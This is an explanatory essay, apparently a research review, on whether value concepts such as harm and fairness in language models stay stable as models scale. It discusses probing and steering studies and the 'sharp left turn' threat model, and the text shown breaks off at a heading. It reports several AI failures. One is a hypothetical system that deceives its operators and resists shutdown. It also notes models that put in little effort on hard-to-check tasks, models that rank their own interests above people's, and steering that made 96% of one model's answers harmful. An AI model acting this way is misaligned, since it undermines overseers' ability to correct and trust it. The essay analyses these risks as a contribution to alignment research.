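# Do stable value concepts in AI models survive a sharp left turn or a change of ontology?

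## What is the argument from stable value concepts, and what do the replies deny?

The argument from stable value concepts comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Today's language models appear to represent harm, fairness, honesty and similar categories in much the same way, even when they differ in size. According to the argument, far more capable systems will represent them that way too, so whatever alignment developers achieve now will carry over. In this debate, a value concept is an internal representation that tracks an evaluative category such as harm, whether or not the model acts on it.

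Critics can accept the observation and still reject the forecast. It is easier to see where in the argument they disagree if we know what researchers measure when they report that a model "has" a concept of harm.

### How researchers read a concept and push on it

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting a vast body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they train it further, for example on sample conversations and human ratings, until it behaves like an assistant. A base model has only gone through pretraining. Researchers often compare it with its post-trained version to find out which stage a property comes from.

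At each layer, the network turns every piece of the text into a long list of numbers. These lists are the model's activations. The model in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) has 16 layers, and each list has 2,048 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. If sentences about cruelty tend to fall on one side of that space and neutral sentences on the other, the direction from the neutral side to the cruelty side is a direction for harm.

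A linear probe finds that direction. The researcher collects sentences about harm and matched neutral ones, runs each through the model, and averages one layer's activations over the sentence into a single list *h*. She then trains weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the harm sentences and negative for the neutral ones. The weights, scaled to length one, give the concept's direction at that layer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* repeats this at 16 layers for six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which gives 96 directions per model. Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The probe is kept linear because a more elaborate classifier might learn the distinction from scratch, whereas a linear one succeeds mainly where the model's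 activations already separate the cases.

Steering tests whether the direction does anything. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, get their directions by a shorter route: they average the activations over scenarios about one category, say care, and subtract the average over contrasting scenarios. They then add the result back in while the model is running:

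*h′ = h + αv*

Here *v* is the direction and *α* sets how hard they push and whether they push toward or away from the concept. They then give the model a questionnaire about moral attitudes and check whether its answers change. Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing about similar work by the AI researcher Owain Evans, compares the method to an internal dial for a trait. She says the dial can be used to influence the associated behaviour but does not explain the model's full conception of an idea as complex as evil.

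A scale ladder is a series of models of increasing size or training compute, otherwise as alike as possible, which researchers measure in the same way. The 14 models that Yu and colleagues studied include a short ladder, Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A small Llama model and a large Qwen model would not make a ladder, because they also differ in training data and developer.

A larger model usually has longer activation lists than a smaller one, so researchers can't directly compare the two models' directions for harm. Instead, they compare how the models arrange the same texts. Calling a concept "the same" in both models therefore means only that it matched on the texts tested, and much of the dispute is about which texts those were.

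### The five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Models of different sizes encode the same value concepts.
2. These concepts help to drive what the models do.
3. The concepts will still be there in much more capable systems.
4. Those systems will apply the concepts to new cases as we would wish.
5. The concepts will still govern what those systems pursue.

The steps concern three different properties of a concept, which the word "stable" tends to blur together. Steps 1 and 3 are about encoding, meaning that a researcher can read the concept from the model's activations. Steps 2 and 5 are about use, the part the concept plays in what the model decides. A skilled fraudster encodes honesty well but uses the concept to work out which lies people will believe. Step 4 is about extension, the set of cases to which the concept applies. Two people can agree that every burglary they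 have heard of is theft and still disagree about whether copying a file is.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave an early version of the argument in a 2020 post, *Alignment By Default*. He argued that a concept like "tree" keeps the information about a heap of molecules that matters to things far away and drops the rest. Networks with different designs will tend to learn that same summary if they have to predict the world with limited capacity. Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

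The other half of his story is that developers train the system on data about what people want, and the system scores well by using the representation of human values it already has, instead of modelling the flawed process that produced the data. He gave this a 10 to 20% chance, assuming the representation exists. Multiplying that by his probability that the representation exists gives 7 to 14%, and his own overall figure was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. So he thought the system would probably encode human values, but was unlikely to become aligned by using them.

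The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more recent and somewhat more hopeful version of the argument in his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that pretraining on human text plausibly gives models a grasp of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, while their motives are still forming. He claims only that this makes the motives more likely to form around those concepts. He grants that a system can understand a concept without being moved by it, and he warns of serious selection effects in the evidence that models contain human-legible concepts.

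### What researchers can measure today

A probe can test step 1. Yu and colleagues examined seven base models, and in every one they could separate all five moral categories they tested from breaches of convention, though in the weakest cases not far above chance.

There is also some evidence for step 2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the questionnaire answers moved roughly in proportion to the size of the push along the moral direction. That is decent evidence that the directions have a causal role, but it covers only questionnaire answers given during a push. It leaves open how much the concept influences a model that is working on a long task of its own without being pushed. Post-training also changed the strength of the effect. The response to a push of a given size rose from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B and fell by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models. Both kinds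 of model had the moral directions before post-training, so what a concept does can evidently change a lot between two versions of one model.

Steps 3 to 5 extrapolate to systems that do not exist yet. Step 3 is the safest, because a system that predicts people well must in some form contain what they care about. Even so, *Alignment By Default* gives a reason for caution. A complete molecular simulation of a person would predict that person perfectly but have no convenient direction representing harm. Wentworth's claim is about systems with limited capacity. He expects real networks to have readable concepts because they lack the capacity to do without shortcuts, and he expects that to remain true for the foreseeable future.

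Researchers can partly test step 4 by inventing strange cases and trying them on current models, but they can't try the cases that only a much more capable system would encounter.

### How 99% agreement can hide total disagreement

Suppose a small model and a large model each sort the same 1,000 cases into harmful and harmless, and agree on 990 of them. This looks like strong evidence that the concept of harm is stable.

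Suppose that 990 of the cases are familiar ones, such as poisonings, thefts and insults, and that ten are unlike anything in either model's training. If the ten disagreements are scattered at random, we should expect about 0.1 of them among the unfamiliar cases, so the models probably agree there too. If the ten disagreements are exactly the ten unfamiliar cases, overall agreement is still 99%, but the models agree on none of the unfamiliar cases. Two models that flipped coins would have agreed on about five of those ten.

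The agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. If half the cases were unfamiliar and the pattern held, the same two models would agree only 50% of the time, even though neither model had changed. A smaller test might also miss the problem. A researcher who draws 100 of the 1,000 cases at random has about a 35% chance of drawing none of the ten unfamiliar ones, and would then report perfect agreement.

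In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith imagines an AI with a concept he calls "schmonesty", which overlaps heavily with human honesty but differs in edge cases. He thinks such an AI may well be honest enough in the cases that matter, much as two people with somewhat different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. The most blatant kinds of rogue behaviour, like killing people or lying about one's motives, are not hard to classify. On this view, the argument needs only a weaker step 4, which requires the right verdict only in dangerous cases.

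Small differences between concepts matter more, though, if the system searches for edge cases than if it merely comes across them. An AI that declines to do dishonest things meets only the cases that arise in its work, but one that tries to be as honest as possible searches for extremes, where honesty and schmonesty differ. Carlsmith also fears that small differences in the concept of manipulation could be catastrophic even without such a search, because a highly capable system will have ways of influencing people that no one has had to classify before.

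### Three replies

The replies attack different steps, and a finding that answers one of them can leave the others untouched.

One reply denies step 4 by pointing to changes in the system's world model. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent whose goal depends on temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum picture of the world in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The old goal doesn't specify how it applies to a world described in these new terms.

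Another reply is that a system that thinks hard about what its values require may change its mind, much as a person who was comfortable eating meat may decide on reflection that it is wrong. This reflective reinterpretation denies step 4, because what the concept applies to changes, and also step 5, because the system may end up setting the value aside.

The remaining reply comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2022 he predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He denies step 5 but can accept the other four, because the system may classify every case of harm exactly as we do while it pursues something else.

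The replies overlap. If a new world model has no counterpart for the old category, step 3 is in doubt as well as step 4. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong puts easy and hard extensions of concepts on one scale. A car in a slightly different colour is trivially still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it is unclear what to do. He considers extending concepts close to the central problem of alignment and uses Soares's left turn to explain why, so for him the denials of steps 4 and 5 are part of one problem.

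None of the three replies needs to dispute step 1, so more probe results from more models will not settle much unless encoding is itself evidence about later use or extension. The two camps disagree about whether it is. Soares wrote in advance that a model's skill at answering moral questions is "not much evidence either way" about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who learns from a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations should also learn from its good behaviour there, and he counts the early arrival of human concepts as a modest reason to expect more good behaviour.

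## Do value concepts stay the same as models grow?

Researchers have found concepts such as harm and fairness in models with half a billion to 70 billion parameters. It is harder to say whether these concepts stay the same as models grow. A small model and a large one can both have a concept but differ in how it relates to neighbouring concepts or how easily noise destroys it. Findings on these points conflict, in one case between two families of models in the same paper.

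### Moral directions in small and large models

Yu and colleagues compared models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built each moral direction from about 200 one-sentence scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral category. If the care direction tracks care, posts about care should lie further along it than posts from a baseline group.

The authority and loyalty directions separate posts about those values from baseline posts, but only weakly. In the median base model, a random post about authority lies further along the authority direction than a random baseline post about 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure is 56%, and chance is 50%. These figures are slightly inflated because Yu and colleagues report each one at the layer where the separation is largest, after excluding any layers where baseline posts tend to lie further along the direction.

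A layer runs backwards when, for example, posts about care score lower than the baseline along the care direction. The share of such layers is a rough measure of how stable the concept is inside a model. Size has opposite effects on this share in the two families with models of more than one size. In the Llama 3.1 base models, it falls from 33% at 8 billion parameters to 25% at 70 billion. Qwen2.5 has no backward layers at 7 billion but many at 14 and 32 billion, mostly in the middle of the network. The larger Qwen models also separate the posts less well in their final layers.

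Size alone probably doesn't make moral concepts more or less stable, since the two families don't move the same way as they grow. Differences in how the two developers train their models may explain this, but two sizes in one family and three in the other are too few to tell. In the Llama family, post-training matters more than size. It cuts the share of backward layers to 4% in the smaller model and 3% in the larger one. It also sharpens the care category in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but blurs all five categories in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Comparing a small base model with a large post-trained one could therefore make an effect of post-training look like an effect of size.

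Yu and colleagues also measured the distances between the categories. Moral Foundations Theory groups care with fairness, because both protect individuals, and groups loyalty, authority and sanctity together, because they bind people into communities. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness is closer to authority than to care. The two exceptions are the base and post-trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

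In the Qwen models, the concept nearest to fairness changes somewhere between 14 and 32 billion parameters. This result comes from one model family and one measure, and the change happens to bring the model closer to the human theory. Still, the categories remain readable at each size while the relations between them shift, and a researcher who checked only whether the concept was present would have missed that shift.

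Loyalty and authority nearly merge in all 14 models. Yu and colleagues suspect this happens because training rewards compliance in general. If so, these models have something closer to a single concept of deference than to the theory's two separate concepts.

### The order in which moral encodings appear

Researchers can also track changes within a single model by probing it at successive points in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this with 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2 with about a billion parameters. The versions run from the untrained network to step 36,000, by which point the model had processed about 76 billion tokens (pieces of text), or 3.5% of its eventual total.

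The task for the linear probes at each step was to distinguish between the two sentences in each matched pair. The table shows when average accuracy first reached 70%. The "words alone" column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier based only on which words occur in the sentence.

| What differs within a pair | Example | Words alone | Reaches 70% at step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
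| A moral word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| A word of praise or blame | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| A mild word that changes the moral sense | bread for a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | correct or scrambled word order | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The order in which the model learns these tests exactly matches their order in the "words alone" column, so it may reflect only how easy each test is, rather than a moral development in which the model learns moral words first and moral context later. Reblitz-Richardson makes this point and doesn't base the argument on the ordering. The last two rows are also too close to rank. The figure of 5,000 comes from the average of four runs, and two of those runs reached 70% only at step 7,000, later than grammar did.

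A different test gives better evidence that the model encodes more than vocabulary. The context sentences come in four types, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles decide the moral sense. In the first type, for example, someone lies to their parents either to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no telltale words with the others. In the fully trained model, the probe got 84.8% right, against 59.8% for the classifier that only counts words. The probe still got 81% right when the held-out type was the one where roles decide, as when a judge takes a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

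This ability to read moral sense from context appears between steps 2,000 and 9,000 and holds steady for the rest of the period. That is decent evidence for the hopeful side of the argument, because a small network learns and keeps something like a general distinction between right and wrong from ordinary text within the first 1% of its training.

The relations between the moral categories settle early too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, a companion paper by the same author, tracked the average cosine between the six moral directions over the same 37 versions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average rises from 0.06 in the untrained network to 0.34 at step 5,000, then drifts down to 0.29 by step 36,000. After that the directions keep moving apart, but very slowly, and the average is 0.26 in the finished model, which was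 trained on about 29 times as much text.

Accuracy alone can't show that a concept is stable, because a probe that is already nearly perfect can stay that way even if the model's representation of the concept changes. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to make each probe fail. Most of the large late-training changes in the initial results disappeared once the noise was scaled to the size of the activations, which differs between layers.

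One difference survived the correction. Reblitz-Richardson took an early version of the model and trained copies of it further on either fables and fairy tales, repeated slogans such as "Stealing is wrong", or Darwin's writing. Probe accuracy was 74 or 75% in all three cases, but the copy trained on slogans tolerated the least noise, with a corrected score of 1.37 against 1.75 for fables and 1.87 for Darwin. The confidence interval for the gap between slogans and fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91, so it only just excludes zero. If the result holds up, two models can have the same probe accuracy even though one represents the concept much less robustly.

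### One billion parameters against seven

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also compares three finished models. Two are versions of OLMo-2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The third, OLMoE, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only about 1.3 billion at a time, because it sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks. Ai2 trained all three on comparable text, so comparing them is a cleaner test of size than comparing models from different developers.

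The results are very similar in all three models. Depending on the layer, the average cosine between the six moral directions is 0.22 to 0.27 in the small model, 0.19 to 0.24 in the larger one, and 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE, so the categories are distinct but overlap slightly. Six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, had an average cosine of only 0.013 when measured the same way in the small model. The overlap therefore seems to have something to do with morality, although it might just reflect the emotional charge of moral sentences, which the experiment didn't control for.

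The paper also finds that the six directions span five dimensions in every model. This follows from the method, which first subtracts the average direction, so the six directions can span at most five dimensions. Six random directions would give the same result, as the paper notes, so the finding is not further evidence of a shared structure.

In a middle layer of the small OLMo model, fairness leans toward authority, as it does in the models that Yu and colleagues studied. The lean in OLMo is only slight, with a cosine of 0.29 for authority and 0.26 for care. Yu and colleagues find sanctity isolated from the other categories in 12 of 14 models, whereas in OLMo it most often pairs with care. The two projects use different sentences and different measures of distance, and either could explain the disagreement about sanctity.

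The moral directions depend heavily on the sentences used to derive them. As a check, the OLMo paper derived the directions in the 7-billion model a second time, from 30 published vignettes written by other researchers. For the same category, the cosine between the old and new directions ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. The cosine between two random directions in a space this large would typically differ from zero by only about 0.02, so the overlap is real. But directions for different categories derived from the same set of sentences had an average cosine of about 0.4. The care direction resembled the fairness direction from its own set more than it resembled the care direction from the other set.

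Some of this mismatch is surely noise, since five vignettes per category is very few. But it is still a reason to be careful with phrases like "the model's concept of care". If two researchers can derive such different care directions from one model, then a difference between the care directions of a small and a large model isn't strong evidence that the concept changed. Agreement between them may also come partly from using the same sentences for both models.

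Another test in the same paper is relevant to extension. The author trained probes on plain statements and applied them to short dilemma stories. The directions carried over well, placing the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs. The cut-offs, set by the constant *b* in each probe, carried over poorly, and the probes scored only 61% as classifiers on the small model and 54% on the larger one.

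This shows that a direction can survive a change in the style of text while the boundary of the category moves, and that going from 1 to 7 billion parameters didn't help. It doesn't show that the models misjudge dilemmas, because the cut-off is part of the researcher's probe.

The two models also look much alike in how they combine concepts in the dilemmas, at least on this measure. When a story sets two value categories against each other, such as care and authority, only about 12% of its direction lies in the plane of those categories in the small model, and 9% in the larger one. For unrelated categories, the figures are 4% and 3%. Most of the rest of the direction probably has to do with conflict between values, or simply with the difference between a story and a statement.

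The paper does report one clear effect of size. Probes on the larger model withstand about twice as much noise (10.6 against 5.0). That difference deserves little weight because the noise is measured in raw units, which by the paper's own account are suitable only when the activations being compared are of similar size. The two models also had different ceilings. A layer that never failed counted as 10 in the small model, while the scale for the larger model went up to 100.

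### Carrying a concept from one model to another

A more direct test is to take a direction from one model and see whether it works in another. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for eleven concepts, including harmfulness, fairness and corrigibility (a readiness to accept correction). The main models were Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

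The two models' activations don't correspond number by number, so the direction needs translating. Huang and colleagues feed the same sentences to both models and stack the activations into two tables, *A* for the source model and *B* for the target. They then use least squares to find the matrix *T* that brings *AT* closest to *B*. To translate the source model's direction for a concept, *v*, they multiply it by *T*, and they add the result, *vT*, to the target's activations as it generates text.

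Without steering, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to the test prompts. When it was steered with a harm direction, 96% of its answers were harmful, whether the direction came from Llama 2 itself or from either of the other two models. Steering with a corrigibility direction raised the probability that Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer to a multiple-choice question from 64% to 91%, again whichever model the direction came from. The effect on its open-ended answers was smaller, from 4.4 to about 5.5 on a ten-point scale. The fairness result is little evidence about fairness, because the test measured how often words such as "women" and "female" appeared.

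The close match between own and borrowed directions looks like strong evidence that the models share a concept. But in the main experiment Huang and colleagues fitted *T* on the same sentences that defined the concept, and then the algebra produces much of the match by itself. For seven of the concepts, corrigibility included, the direction is a difference between two averages, like those of Yu and colleagues. Write this as *v = cA* for the source and *u = cB* for the target, where *c* is a row of positive and negative weights that marks which sentences are which. Let *E = B − AT* be the errors of the fit. The translated direction then misses the target's own direction by

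*u − vT = cE*

Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the source activations. So if a linear readout of the source model can reproduce the labels in *c* exactly, *cE* is zero, and the borrowed direction is identical to the target's own. This always happens when there are fewer sentences than dimensions and the activations are linearly independent, even if the two models have nothing in common.

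In a more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on sentences about one concept and used it to transfer a different one. They report that this also works. The algebra doesn't guarantee this result, so it is evidence that the two models arrange their concepts in a similar way.

They also report that directions from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters can steer Qwen2 7B, which is 14 times larger. This result bears most directly on growth, and it suggests that a larger model still responds to a smaller model's version of a concept, at least within one family. It doesn't show whether the larger model also draws distinctions that the smaller one lacks.

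### From abstract values to concrete choices

People can define a value well but fail to recognise it in practice. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar is true of language models, using six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, from equality and integrity to rest and satiety.

The probes were trained on passages that discuss a value in the abstract, such as what patriotism means, and then applied to stories about particular events and to the reasoning behind particular decisions. In all six models, probes gave higher scores to texts about the value they were trained on than to texts about other values. For example, a probe trained only on abstract discussions of curiosity can pick out a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary. The smaller and larger models showed the same pattern, although the range of sizes is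 narrow.

Steering gave less consistent results. When Zhang and colleagues steered a model along a value's direction, it became more likely to identify that value in a story and to choose the option that fitted it. The same steering had no visible effect on whether the model classified an abstract passage as being about the value. They suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, or that these passages may lie in a region where steering has no observable effect.

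Stable anchors would support the argument from stable value concepts, but differences in the models' initial certainty could explain the whole asymmetry. The models were already almost certain about the abstract passages, whereas Zhang and colleagues had removed the stories and choices about which the models were almost certain. If a push adds 2 to the log-odds of each answer, an answer with a probability of 50% rises to 88%, while one at 99.9% rises to 99.99%, a change too small to see on a graph. A fair comparison would use abstract passages and stories about which the models were equally unsure.

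The remaining evidence suggests that steering a model along value directions affects its concrete choices, though it may affect other things as well. Yu and colleagues found that steering along moral directions also shifted the models' answers about their political views, consistent with the links between moral and political views that psychologists find in people. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also reports some steering effects, but it lacks the obvious control of steering equally hard in a random direction.

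### What models say they value

Researchers can also ask models about their values instead of examining their activations. Yu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a consistent ranking. Larger models were more consistent, and their rankings were more similar to one another.

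More consistent values are not necessarily better ones. *Utility Engineering* also found that some models ranked their own interests above those of some people. Agreement among larger models on that ranking would not be reassuring.

Other findings cast doubt on whether such answers reflect settled values. Nunes and colleagues, whom Yu and colleagues also cite, found gaps in 2024 between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases. In 2022, Simmons found that models adapt their moral justifications to the political identity of the person asking. These studies tested older models, but the problem of method remains. A larger model that is better at working out what a questionnaire is meant to measure will give more consistent answers, whatever role its value concepts play elsewhere.

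### Are the models really converging?

Many of these studies relate to a broader idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners try to understand the world from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, each training set is a different set of shadows.

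Testing the hypothesis requires a score for how similar two models' activations are. One common method takes a set of texts and computes, within each model, how similar the activations for each text are to those for every other text. This gives one table of similarities per model, and the score measures how closely the two tables agree.

Unfortunately, the width of the models can raise this score even when they have nothing in common. Suppose the activations of both models are pure random noise, with *d* numbers per text, and we compare them on *n* texts. For the standard version of the score, known as linear centred kernel alignment, the expected result is approximately

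*d / (d + n)*

With 1,000 texts, two random models score about 0.34 at width 512 and about 0.80 at width 4,096. These scores would look like convergence if plotted against model size. The effect is smaller in real models because their activations are far from random and vary along fewer dimensions, but it goes in the same direction.

Deeper models can also appear more similar just because they have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two models with 16 layers have 256 pairs, and two with 32 layers have 1,024. Because the scores are noisy, the best of 1,024 will tend to be higher than the best of 256.

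A common remedy is to shuffle the texts in one model, so that they no longer correspond to those in the other, and measure the score again. Only the part of the original score above this shuffled score counts as evidence of similarity. Work published in February 2026 found that much of the apparent global convergence is an artefact of width and depth, but that models still tend to agree locally, about which few texts are most similar to a given text. With 1,000 texts and ten neighbours each, chance agreement on this local measure is about 1% at any width. The claim that models converge only in this local sense is called the Aristotelian hypothesis.

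If the Platonic version is right, a larger model's concept of harm would stand in roughly the same relation to everything else as a smaller model's does, including to cases no one has tested. This would support step 3 of the argument, that the concepts will still be there in more capable systems. It would also give some support to step 4, that those systems will apply the concepts to new cases as we would wish. It would not support step 5, which is about what the systems pursue.

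If only the Aristotelian version is right, the support for step 4 is much weaker. Two models could both represent a poisoning as similar to a stabbing, and flattery as similar to charm, but differ in how they relate these clusters to each other. They would then classify familiar cases the same way but might classify a new form of psychological influence differently if it has no close neighbours. A linear direction is especially vulnerable to this problem because it divides the whole space in two, including regions where the models have had little or no training data.

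The transfer experiments are some evidence that the agreement between models is more than local. If a map fitted on sentences about one concept also works for another, as Huang and colleagues report, the two models must share some structure beyond each concept's immediate surroundings. But most of the concepts come from one collection of multiple-choice questions with a similar format, so the models may represent the sentences more similarly than the concepts' names suggest.

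## Why might capabilities generalize further than alignment?

Even if models of every size share one concept of harm, we don't know what a much more capable system will do with it. Soares predicts a sharp left turn because he thinks capabilities generalize further than alignment. His post expands on an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster.

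### How the argument runs

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, they avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral dilemmas as well as any other kind of question. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes good at things far beyond its training. Its ability to judge risks accurately carries over, but its willingness to let people switch it off doesn't, and it starts to deceive its operators when that is useful.

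Capabilities might generalize further than alignment partly because a system can learn the same lessons about thinking from almost every task. A system that debugs software, plays chess and plans a chemical synthesis does better at all three if it keeps track of evidence and checks its plans for flaws. Soares compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for anything you count. He calls competence an attractor well, meaning that learners with very different starting points tend to converge on the same way of thinking.

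Capabilities might also generalize further because false beliefs tend to get corrected. When a system has a false belief, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back": its predictions fail, and training can fix whatever produced them. The world provides no similar correction for a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere.

The textbook picture of a rational decision makes the difference easier to see. In that picture, a system picks the action *a* with the highest value of

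*Σ P(s | a) · U(s)*

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*. *P(s | a)* is the probability the system gives to outcome *s* if it takes action *a*, and *U(s)* is how much it values that outcome. Real AI systems needn't contain anything so tidy. But whenever a system like this acts, it sees what happened and can correct *P*. No outcome tells it that *U* was wrong.

Training puts some pressure on *U*, but only through the choices the system makes. Suppose one assistant values users being well informed and another values users being pleased. As long as the raters catch and dislike every falsehood, the two assistants may give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Their answers diverge on questions the raters can't check, and by then both assistants are equally good at chemistry. This is what Soares means when he says the attractor well has a free parameter, namely what the system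 is optimizing for.

When two goals earn the same reward, training may be more likely to produce the one that is easier for the network to learn. Wentworth hopes this favours goals built from concepts the network already has. Yudkowsky thinks competence has a simple core that training can find, but alignment doesn't. Neither has shown how large the effect is in real networks.

Training doesn't fully determine a system's beliefs either, because the data don't cover everything, so it isn't quite right that reality settles beliefs and leaves goals open. But a system can gather more evidence, and it has a reason to, since false beliefs make it worse at getting whatever it values.

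In these terms, a concept like harm belongs mainly to *P*. A system that deals with people needs it to predict what they will object to, so pressure to predict well will keep the concept accurate. But that pressure doesn't require *U* to refer to harm. If this is right, Soares would expect us to find the same concept in larger and larger models.

The argument so far is only that nothing holds the goal in place. Both men add that competence works against some of what developers train in. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running, or as Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compares training a system to accept shutdown to training a good calculator to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The calculator may learn to give that answer on the training problems, but everything else it has learned about arithmetic implies 444, so the exception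 will probably fail on new problems.

The comparison assumes that the system already has a goal that shutdown would interfere with. A system whose only goal is to finish the current answer, or whose goal is to defer to its operators, has much less reason to resist shutdown. The claim about constraints is therefore only as strong as the claim that training leaves the system with some far-reaching goal nobody chose.

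### A prediction in several parts

People who reject the sharp left turn often reject different parts of it. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits it into three main claims and two optional ones. The right-hand column of this table adds an observation that would count against each claim.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
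| Capabilities carry over to many new domains without special training | Systems keep needing separate training for each domain |
| Optional: they do so in all domains at the same time | Some skills run years ahead of others |
| Optional: they do so abruptly | Skills improve smoothly from one system to the next |
| Alignment methods that worked before fail during the transition | The same methods keep working across several large jumps |
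| People can't step in, because they don't notice or can't fix the problem in time | Developers catch and repair such failures early |

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest how an abrupt change could happen even if every skill improves gradually. Many skills might depend on a single missing one, such as the system's understanding of its own situation, and suddenly become much more useful once the system has it. An abrupt change could also come from learning outside training. A system might write documents for its own later use, or search for prompts that make it think better, and these could improve it faster than its developers' training does.

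One of the group later added that serious danger doesn't require either of the optional claims. It requires that capabilities generalize widely, that people fail to step in, and that some weaker form of the claim that alignment methods stop working is true. Smooth progress in AI would therefore be much stronger evidence against a *sharp* turn than against a turn of any kind. Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack, and his argument doesn't require a system that rewrites its own code.

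### Could anything prove it wrong?

Soares predicted that models would improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. He used an analogy to explain why he discounts skill at moral questions. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that gives us no reason to think a much smarter chimpanzee would give up its hunger drive and eat only for the sake of its genes.

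He also raised the objection that a view is unfalsifiable if no good news can count against it. He answered that he was ruling out particular findings as evidence, not all evidence. He admitted that his model is awkward in one respect, because people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

The first half of this answer is sound. Suppose someone gives Soares's view and a hopeful view equal odds, and both views give a 95% chance that models will learn to answer moral questions well. When models do learn this, the odds stay equal. If Soares's view had given that result only a 70% chance, the view's probability would have dropped from 50% to about 42%. How much the result counts against his view therefore depends on what the view predicted, and he put that prediction in writing.

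But Carlsmith also insists that the rule applies in both directions. If we expect models to look well aligned before the turn, then misbehaviour in current models is only weak evidence that the turn will happen.

Soares names three things that could change his mind about the sharp left turn. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. So might seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he can't say which thresholds and only hopes to recognize them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. Yudkowsky argues that a system can seriously consider overpowering its creators only once it is able to, so the most important test first happens when failure is already dangerous.

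A theory with no stated threshold can always survive by moving the date, and this is a real weakness. The mechanism behind it is easier to test. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of the post, insists that the turn is a claim about specific dynamics, and complains that many readers take it for an observation that capabilities have so far generalized more than alignment. If the dynamics are as described, they should leave traces in systems we already have:

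- Training to accept shutdown should fail more often when shutdown costs a system more of its task. Trained habits that cost nothing, such as a polite tone, should last.
- Models with the same scores in training should differ more in what they pursue in new situations than in what they can do there.

If researchers looked carefully and found neither pattern, the case for a turn at any date would be much weaker. Some early results fit Soares's view. For example, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training one model on documents meant to make it more aligned changed its behaviour in tests close to the training material, but not in realistic chat and agent tests.

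There are also hints that measures of alignment can mislead. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's published descriptions of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which suggest that the models are very well aligned, with the writer's experience that they often aren't. The writer reports that models barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check. This is one observer's impression, and an attentive user can already see the gap it describes, whereas the gap that worries Soares would stay hidden until a system was far more capable.

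### People can judge what they can't bring about

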